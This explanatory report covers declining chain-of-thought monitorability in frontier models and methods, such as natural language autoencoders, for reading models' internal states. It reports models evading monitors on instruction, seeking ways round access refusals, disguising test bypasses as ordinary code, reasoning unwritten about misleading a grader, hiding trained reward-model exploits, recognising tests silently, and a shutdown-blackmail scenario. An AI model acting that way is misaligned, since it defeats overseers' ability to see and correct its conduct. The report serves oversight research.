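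Cost is a more immediate motive. Kahn reports that business customers complain about the price of advanced models, and designs that write fewer tokens or need less memory are cheaper to run. Competitors also find it harder to copy unwritten reasoning by training their own models on it. Models can learn to reason in activations without the long written demonstrations that developers would otherwise have to collect for each kind of problem.

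Cached states are much larger than text, however. A 60-layer model that stores 2,048 numbers per token at each layer, at two bytes each, would send about 246 megabytes for a 1,000-token message that takes about 4 kilobytes as text. That size may be acceptable for agents in the same data centre, but agents run by different companies on different models have good practical reasons to keep using text.

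### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged in its safety overview that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI tested this using the evaluations by Guan and colleagues and three environments added since, with GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort as the monitor. In this part of the testing, OpenAI did not encourage Astra to hide anything.

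| What the monitor read | Astra's average score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and were more often empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of equal length. But users choose a level of effort rather than a number of tokens, and at medium effort Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

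Length does not explain everything. In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer chains of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better. On coding tasks that cannot be done honestly, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, and it traced some of the smaller differences between the models to mistakes by the monitor or the grader.

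Astra evaded monitors more often than Sol when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text.

Astra also needs its written reasoning less. When OpenAI prevented the model from reasoning in text, a setting it does not plan to offer to customers, Astra could complete far more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold, measured by the time a person would need. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 10% of such tasks, Astra would solve about 49%.

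OpenAI measured controllability with CoT-Control, the suite of instructions about how a model should write its reasoning, and compared chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction. OpenAI reported scores only for question-answering tasks. It had found that these scores closely track those for the full suite.

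Two of OpenAI's examples show how different these instructions can be. In one, the models had to alternate capital and small letters while they solved a problem about fast particles. Astra's text looked strange but still contained the whole calculation. In the other, they had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. A monitor would learn nothing from that description. But recalling a name takes no chain of steps, so the example doesn't show that Astra could do a long calculation in the same way.

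OpenAI released Astra despite these results because its tests suggested that the model was better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. However, OpenAI judged misbehaviour in that simulation from the chain of thought, which had become less informative. If monitors had become half as likely to notice a problem in Astra's text, flags would have halved with no change in behaviour. Tests of what the models did are better evidence. After meeting a warning or a refusal of access during a task, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

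### Whether looping caused the fall

Two days before the release, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was using recurrent depth, a looping architecture, in Astra, and that the technique carried security risks (*OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, 2026). According to Kahn, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Astra therefore appears to have both a looped design and lower monitorability, but this does not show that one caused the other.

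OpenAI said Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with its earlier models. The company was quite confident that changes in architecture did not explain the rise, and fairly confident that no significant pressure from graders had acted directly on the reasoning. That statement covers only controllability. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to models becoming more intelligent and not to changes in architecture. Understanding AI accepts that smarter models may naturally write less, but considers looping a likely contributor because Astra can often answer easier questions with no chain of thought.

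OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November with Korbak among its authors, gives architecture a larger role than the September statements did. It examined controllability and ability without a chain of thought, two indirect signs of monitorability. Ability without a chain of thought improved with some architectural changes, and also when the base model, the network before reinforcement learning, became better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could raise controllability.

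Inc. Russia, a business magazine, adds that the study covered models from GPT-5 to Astra, and that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in separate tests. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect. The company's findings are compatible with what it said in September, because a design could help models do more without writing while reinforcement learning caused Astra's jump in controllability.

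Part of the disagreement may arise because the two sides hold different things constant. Suppose a developer trained two models on the same data, one looped and one not. If the models were equally capable, they might be equally easy to monitor, and the developer could truthfully say that looping had made no difference to monitorability. But if they cost the same, the looped model would probably be more capable and write less. A company with a fixed budget compares designs at equal cost, so looping could lower monitorability in practice by making capability cheaper.

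### The dispute over precedent

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote on the day of the press report that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Gizmodo. A few hours after the report appeared, Pachocki said that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He wrote that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable, but said the reasons did not depend on architecture.

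By that measure, Astra's looping is modest. A 60-layer model looped twice has the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model, and the forum post on Astra's architecture argues that the looped model is not inherently harder to monitor. The post's figure of three or four loops for Astra is a guess. Outsiders cannot check Pachocki's figure, because OpenAI has not published either model's depth.

Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra than about what would follow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, which he said would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote before Pachocki responded that if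 the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Looping gives these worries a specific basis, because a looped model may be able to get deeper by running more loops than it usually did in training, as Huginn did. To make an ordinary model deeper, a developer has to train more layers, which is slow and expensive. Competition could tempt developers to increase the number of loops, but this doesn't work for every design, and in some experiments results became unpredictable beyond the number used in training. Loopie's two loops also suggest that a small number may currently be the most economical. If so, cost would limit depth for now, though a better training method could change that.

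### Proposals to track or limit such designs

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability. Neither their paper nor the Frontier Model Forum's later brief sets a numerical limit for companies.

Redwood Research responded to the news about Astra on 10 September by proposing that companies regularly publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across their near-frontier models. These are all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. The proposal includes research prototypes that no customer will use, partly because a design is easier to abandon early in its development. A third party would verify the figures, and could rely on staff interviews and a whistleblower channel instead of seeing the architecture.

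The proposal suggests that companies state depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated the same way. If Pachocki had compared Astra with such a model instead of GPT-4, outsiders could have done at least half of the calculation themselves. Because depth doesn't account for some communication between agents, companies would also disclose whether their agents exchange activations, share memories stored as activations, or receive parts of each other's caches.

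Another measure would compare what a model can do without a chain of thought with what it can do overall. If a new design raises the model's ability without a chain of thought much more than past progress would predict, it may be shifting reasoning out of the text. This measure is a useful addition because reporting Astra's depth alone would not have shown how much more it can do without writing.

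Redwood Research also wants companies to share evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and to let outside experts examine it and run their own experiments. Each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly how much computing power and how many researchers it devotes to such designs. Redwood Research thinks the public interest justifies giving up some trade secrets. The proposal wouldn't forbid any design, so a company could still build a very deep model after reporting it accurately.

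OpenAI says in the system card that it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit", which it does not specify, unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It adds that monitors might in future read activations, or models might report their own misconduct.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an observer who credits them with central roles in efforts towards a monitorability standard shared by several developers. The three researchers' open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, defended close work with outside safety organisations. According to Understanding AI, the letter also asked for a firmer commitment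 from frontier companies not to proceed with developments that further reduce monitorability for as long as they rely on it for safety.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns, but it agreed with the researchers about monitorability. In a 9 October note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company wrote that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". It was also finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. OpenAI did not specify a standard or deadline in the note, or name any other company that had agreed to take part.

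A commitment that covered only architecture would leave much of the problem unsolved. In its November study, OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Two of the causes it named are better text prediction and more reinforcement learning, which are how developers ordinarily improve a model. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported, based on the institute's own pre-release testing, that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

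## Translating internal states into text

As models write down less of their reasoning, overseers have more reason to look for it in the activations. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum judged the existing tools for reading activations inferior to a written chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic published a method that turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. The English reads well whether or not it is accurate, so overseers need to know what would make a translation correct and how to check it.

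### When a vector and a sentence mean the same thing

Developers can train translation software for human languages on texts that exist in both languages, but no such texts exist for vectors. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) faced this problem in *Translating Neuralese* with small networks that had learned to send each other lists of 64 numbers while playing cooperative games. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding.

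Their criterion compares what a listener would believe after each message. A vector and a sentence match if both lead the listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. The following formula measures how far apart the beliefs are:

mismatch = average over contexts of Σₛ p(s | vector) × ln[p(s | vector) ÷ p(s | sentence)]

Here s is a situation the speaker might be in, p(s | vector) is the probability the listener assigns to s after receiving the vector, and a context is what the listener can already see. The mismatch is 0 when the beliefs are identical and grows as they diverge. The best translation is the sentence with the smallest mismatch.

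Suppose the other car is either crossing or waiting, with equal probability, and the listener can see nothing that helps it decide. People who play the game choose between three sentences. (The numbers are invented.)

| Message | Sent when crossing | Sent when waiting | Listener's belief that the car is crossing | Mismatch with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vector | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0 |
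| "Crossing" | 40% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.037 |
| "Hello" | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| "Waiting" | 10% | 40% | 0.20 | 1.15 |

For "Crossing", the belief is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and the mismatch is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2) = 0.037, which makes "Crossing" the best translation. A more conventional method would pick "Hello", because people use it most often in the situations where the network sends the vector (50% of the time, compared with 37% for "Crossing"). But "Hello" gives the listener no information about the car.

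Andreas and colleagues compare what listeners believe rather than what they do. They explain their choice with a game in which the listener pulls one lever for large shapes and another for small ones, and has words only for "few" and "many" sides. Telling the listener that a hexagon has few sides makes it pull the right lever but gives it a false belief about the shape. People who want to understand a network need true beliefs. Preserving beliefs also limits how much a translation can hurt teamwork. In simple games with rewards between 0 and 1, a mismatch of at most D lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D). For "Crossing" this bound is 0.27, so the guarantee is loose even for a good translation.

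Matching beliefs worked better than the conventional method in games about colours and birds, but the driving game was much harder. In the driving game, a simulated human listener had to choose which of two situations the speaker was in. It chose correctly 57% of the time from translated vectors, 77% from people's own messages and 50% from random translations.

The method also needs records of people doing the same task in words, and it can only choose from phrases they used. No such records exist for the computation in a language model's 40th layer. The criterion is still useful for judging newer translators, because a good translation should give its reader true beliefs about the model's state.

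### Translators that answer questions

Later researchers trained language models to translate activations into text. They needed activations whose correct descriptions they already knew, so they created situations that fixed the answer. In LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, an instruction early in a conversation determines some property of what follows. For example, a user might ask the model to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The researchers take an activation from the conversation, ask the translator how the assistant engages the user, and train it to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

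In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained such translators, which they called activation oracles, on a wider range of tasks. They added classification tasks and also had the translators predict the text around an activation. The prediction tasks need no manual labelling because ordinary documents can supply the answers.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can train these translators only where they can find out what an activation encodes. Overseers most want translations of activations whose content researchers can't find out. A question can also suggest its own answer. If the shop's owner asks whether the agent plans to edit the failing test, a translator might answer yes because the question makes that plan sound plausible.

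The same researchers trained question-answering translators for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that rewording a question could change scores by about 10%. One translator, asked about a case that involved bypassing electronic locks, confidently answered with an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. The researchers used a minimal training recipe, so translators trained with a better one may make fewer such mistakes.

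### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a code and then rebuilds the input from it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the input is an activation and the code is English text. Nobody has to supply a question or a correct answer, because the system can compare the rebuilt activation with the original.

The method uses three copies of the model under study. The target model stays unchanged and supplies activations, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages describing the activation, in response to a fixed prompt where the activation replaces the numbers for one token. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It takes only the verbalizer's text as input and outputs a list of numbers that should match the original activation.

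Training tries to minimise the reconstruction error:

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

In this formula h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and the bars mean that the squared differences between their numbers are added up. If an activation were just (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction (0.8, 0.6), the error would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report results as the fraction of variance explained:

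reconstruction score = 1 − error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation

If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.40 and the reconstructions gave 0.08, the score would be 0.8. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

In the first of two training stages, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads passages cut off at random points and describes what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. This stage usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

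The second stage needs no external descriptions. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and reinforcement learning favours the texts that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation with the smallest error. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to use these texts better. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the style it learned in the first stage. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

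This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the verbalizer's output became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. The first stage and the style penalty keep the output in English, but they can't ensure that its claims are true.

### What the translations revealed about Claude

In one demonstration, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Translations of its internal state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half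 the time.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The language appeared in the translations long before the model switched to it, and the translations suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. These examples strongly support the translations because anyone can recognise the fault without an NLA.

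In a third case, the experimenters rigged the model's code tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations indicated that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output, supported this. Deception appeared in the translations only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

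In another experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it that even numbers earned a reward. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the translation and used the difference to alter the activation, the model gave odd numbers more often. They warn that the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and that they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public API. For Claude Mythos Preview, translations from one training task indicated that the model was reasoning about how to mislead the grader without writing that reasoning down.

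### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Developers can search its chain of thought for remarks about being tested, but the model may recognise a test without writing about it. In one simulated scenario, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut it down. It did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But translations of its internal states described the scenario as constructed to manipulate the model.

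To measure this across many runs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. Another model checked whether each translation referred to a test, and one positive result was enough to flag the transcript. The checker agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 translations they had graded by hand.

Anthropic reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned being tested in any of them. It flagged 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and under 1% of real Claude.ai conversations. It also flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, both discussions about designing evaluations.

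These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled, which was 50. If 0.6% of the tokens in every SWE-bench transcript produced a reference to a test, sampling 50 tokens from each would flag 26% of the transcripts, and sampling 100 would flag 45%. The researchers therefore recommend the measure for comparing evaluations or conditions, not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

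They also changed conditions that should make the model more or less suspicious. They altered its activations along a direction associated with being tested, and the number of flagged transcripts rose or fell as expected. Then they rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. No rewritten set produced more flags than the original, but some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

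Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that these checks don't establish what the model believes, because a state that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would also differ between tests and real use. The objection is fair for the comparison with real use and for the rewritten prompts. It is weaker for the altered activations, because the prompt's wording stayed the same. But the researchers had derived the direction by comparing a prompt about testing with another prompt, so it may represent the topic of testing in general rather than a belief about the current conversation.

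Developers could also ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this question lets the model reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed, and that the model might not answer honestly. A verbalizer reads only one activation, and its reward doesn't depend on whether the answer makes the target model look good. But it can miss suspicion that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the translations flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the written text did, probably because few of the 50 sampled tokens fell in the passage where the model stated its suspicion.

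### The search for a planted motive

In the auditing experiment, the researchers knew the correct answer in advance. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit errors in reward models. Its training included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 such errors, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal this.

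An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. It succeeded if its report showed that the model had learned about these errors. Listing strange habits, such as the chocolate, was not enough. According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the model's training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for interpreting activations.

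This is at least a fourfold improvement, though most audits still failed. If attempts were independent, 20 audits with a 12% success rate would have a 92% chance of producing at least one correct report. The developer would then need some other way to tell which of the 20 reports was correct. In this experiment, the graders knew the motive because researchers had planted it.

The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for errors in reward models. Descriptions from NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through included individual habits but not what connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have such research to guide the choice of layer.

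Translations mainly helped by connecting strange habits that the auditors had already seen. They didn't significantly increase the number of habits that auditors found. They also didn't help when the auditor could search only the documents from the model's early training, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the invented study and may have mentioned it from memory rather than reading it from the activation. This hardly matters for the audit, since the auditor wants to know what the model has learned. But a developer who wants to know what an agent was considering just before it deleted a file needs text that comes from the agent's activation at that moment.

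### Useful text full of invented details

NLAs often make false claims about the text that the target model has just read. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked each claim in the translations against the source text. In a second test, an AI reader saw only the translation and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten options. The table shows their results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models.

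| Target model | Claims the source contradicted or didn't support | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

Both results are possible because a claim can be wrong in detail but right about the subject. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model had read about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the translation named a specific source that the text didn't mention. That detail is false, but a reader can still infer from it that the text is about Korean history, which is enough to rule out nine unrelated continuations. A translation that is right only about the subject wouldn't help an investigator who needs to know which file an agent intends to delete.

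The first column probably overstates the errors somewhat. Lek and colleagues checked claims only against the text, so an accurate report of something planned but not yet written, such as the rabbit in the couplet, could count as unsupported.

The two groups found different effects of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open-weight models, an index that combined unsupported claims with writing faults rose as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and judges, which may account for the difference. Better reconstruction did not make the claims more accurate in either study.

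Part of the problem, according to Lek and colleagues, is that the reconstructor has to produce a single best guess. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west, and the text correctly rules out north and south. East and west still cancel out, so the best guess is no closer than before, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation. If that noisy version could mean either north or east, the same text rules out north, and the verbalizer is rewarded.

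In tests, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness while adding far fewer unsupported claims and writing faults. For Gemma-3-12B, 61% of claims were still unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% under the original method, so readers couldn't trust any given sentence on its own.

### When the reconstructor understands a false text

An NLA can reconstruct an internal state accurately even when almost everything in its text is wrong. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (2026), Zhang and Turner tested how much the descriptions from the first stage of training matter. NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B could withstand some irrelevant statements in those descriptions. But when an NLA was initialized with entirely implausible statements, 99.3% of the statements it later produced were also implausible, yet its reconstructions were nearly as accurate as those of ordinary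 NLAs.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in translations for the same Qwen model. He replaced 1,517 claims, one at a time, with false alternatives and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the changes had a clear effect. The test isn't very sensitive, since it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the share that affected the reconstruction would still be under 8%. Paraphrasing the whole text did little harm, but removing its content words ruined the reconstruction, which therefore seems to depend mostly on the text's general subject.

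Dingeto also found private codes in small artificial worlds where he knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor relied on some false wording. A second reconstructor, which had never trained with that verbalizer, was mostly unaffected by the false wording but still used the true claims. Developers could apply the same check to larger systems, because a code that two networks learned together is less likely to work on a third.

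Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing translations, shuffling their paragraphs and putting them into French. The score barely changed, so the information probably isn't hidden in punctuation or exact word choice. But these tests don't rule out a consistent false meaning. If the verbalizer always wrote "Germany" for activations about France, a French version would contain "Allemagne" and the reconstructor would still produce an activation about France.

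Dingeto's proposed remedy changes the target model instead of the translator. During training, simple predictors learn to read chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. An independent detector can then check the translator's claims. In a small model of 160 million parameters, the detector ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. Developers would have to choose the facts in advance, so the method would help little with a motive nobody had anticipated.

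### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstructing an activation from its text translation tests whether the text identifies the activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. They imagine a translation with two claims, that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second, which is the one an overseer would act on, could be false or missing without much effect on the reconstruction score.

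Some researchers prefer tests that change the internal state and observe the result. In an earlier study of Haiku 3.5, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The test could have shown that they were wrong about the feature's role. These tests take a lot of work for each prompt, which is why easier methods, such as translating the state into text, are attractive.

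The experiments with rhymes and rewards are a partial reply, because changing the translation changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept that the states affected the outputs but deny that this shows a belief, since editing a representation of the instructions could have the same effect. An overseer may only need to know how a state affects behaviour, not whether it counts as a belief. But each test checks only the state that the researchers changed, not the other sentences in the same translation.

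Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree about the limits. They advise readers to look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, because these are more often true than isolated details, and to confirm any important finding by another method. They established the first rule only for claims about the text, which they could check, and it may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

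Šekrst and Geld reply that confirmation is hardest to get for the behaviour that most worries overseers. A developer can check an odd habit against the training data, but for a hidden aim in a real model there is no record of planted behaviour to check against. The language-switching case suggests that confirmation is sometimes possible without such a record, since the researchers found a cause that nobody had planted. A translation that points to a checkable fact can be very useful even if it is unreliable, but one that mentions nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, because the NLA may have read the wrong layer or token.

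Some states may also have no translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other tools can detect it in the activations. The researchers don't know how much safety-relevant information is like this, though such gaps didn't seem to prevent their audits from working.

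### The cost of reading every token

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and each activation covers one layer at one token. Translating 300 tokens of reasoning at a single layer therefore produces about 150,000 tokens of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. At that length, the translation would be about 5 million tokens long. Some transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in were themselves millions of tokens long.

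Reading a sample takes much less work but can miss what matters. If a plan occupies 1% of a run, 50 random tokens have a 61% chance of missing it. A detector for one property that takes little compute could scan every activation and flag places to translate, though it would find only what it was built to find. The chain of thought, the messages and the action log could also help a developer choose what to translate. If an agent rewrites a failing test, for example, the developer could translate the activations just before the edit.

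Training also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B translator took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised its score from 0.38 to 0.71. Translation requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use this method to check a model that its developer keeps private. They can try it on two open-weight models through Neuronpedia, a website that offers a public demonstration with Anthropic. The site carries a warning about invented details and a request to researchers for reliable tests that a translator can't easily game.

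### Models and agents that communicate in vectors

The NLA experiments described here used models that write their reasoning as text. Translation is needed more for models such as Coconut, which feed their activations back as input, but a translator for them is harder to train. The first stage of NLA training relies on descriptions of text the model has read, and a chain of fed-back activations contains no new text to describe. The second stage could use those activations directly because it needs no correct answers, but Zhang and Turner's result suggests that false assumptions from the first stage could persist through the second.

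A short text also can't hold everything an activation might. At up to 17 bits each, 500 tokens carry at most 8,500 bits, about a fifteenth of what an activation of 8,192 numbers can hold. A translation might therefore mention that an activation contains customer names, but it couldn't list 1,000 of them.

Agents that pass each other their caches would be even harder to monitor in this way. An NLA reads the activation at one layer, but a cache covers every layer, so developers would need to train a different kind of translator. At 500 tokens for each position and layer, translating a 1,000-token message from a 60-layer model would produce 30 million tokens of English.

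The direct evidence about agents that exchange vectors comes from Andreas and colleagues' small networks, and in the driving game the translations were only slightly better than random ones. Experimenters could apply the researchers' criterion to a modern system by giving people the translated messages and asking them questions about the sender's situation, such as which file it had just read. Correct answers would show that the translation gives readers true beliefs, which a good reconstruction score doesn't show.

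A second test could show whether the translation leaves out something the recipient uses. Experimenters would turn the translation back into a vector, send it in place of the original and see whether the recipient acts differently. The result may depend on the layer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced an activation in Opus 4.6 outright with one rebuilt from the edited couplet translation, the model's rhyme didn't change. In Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research located the planning, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse".
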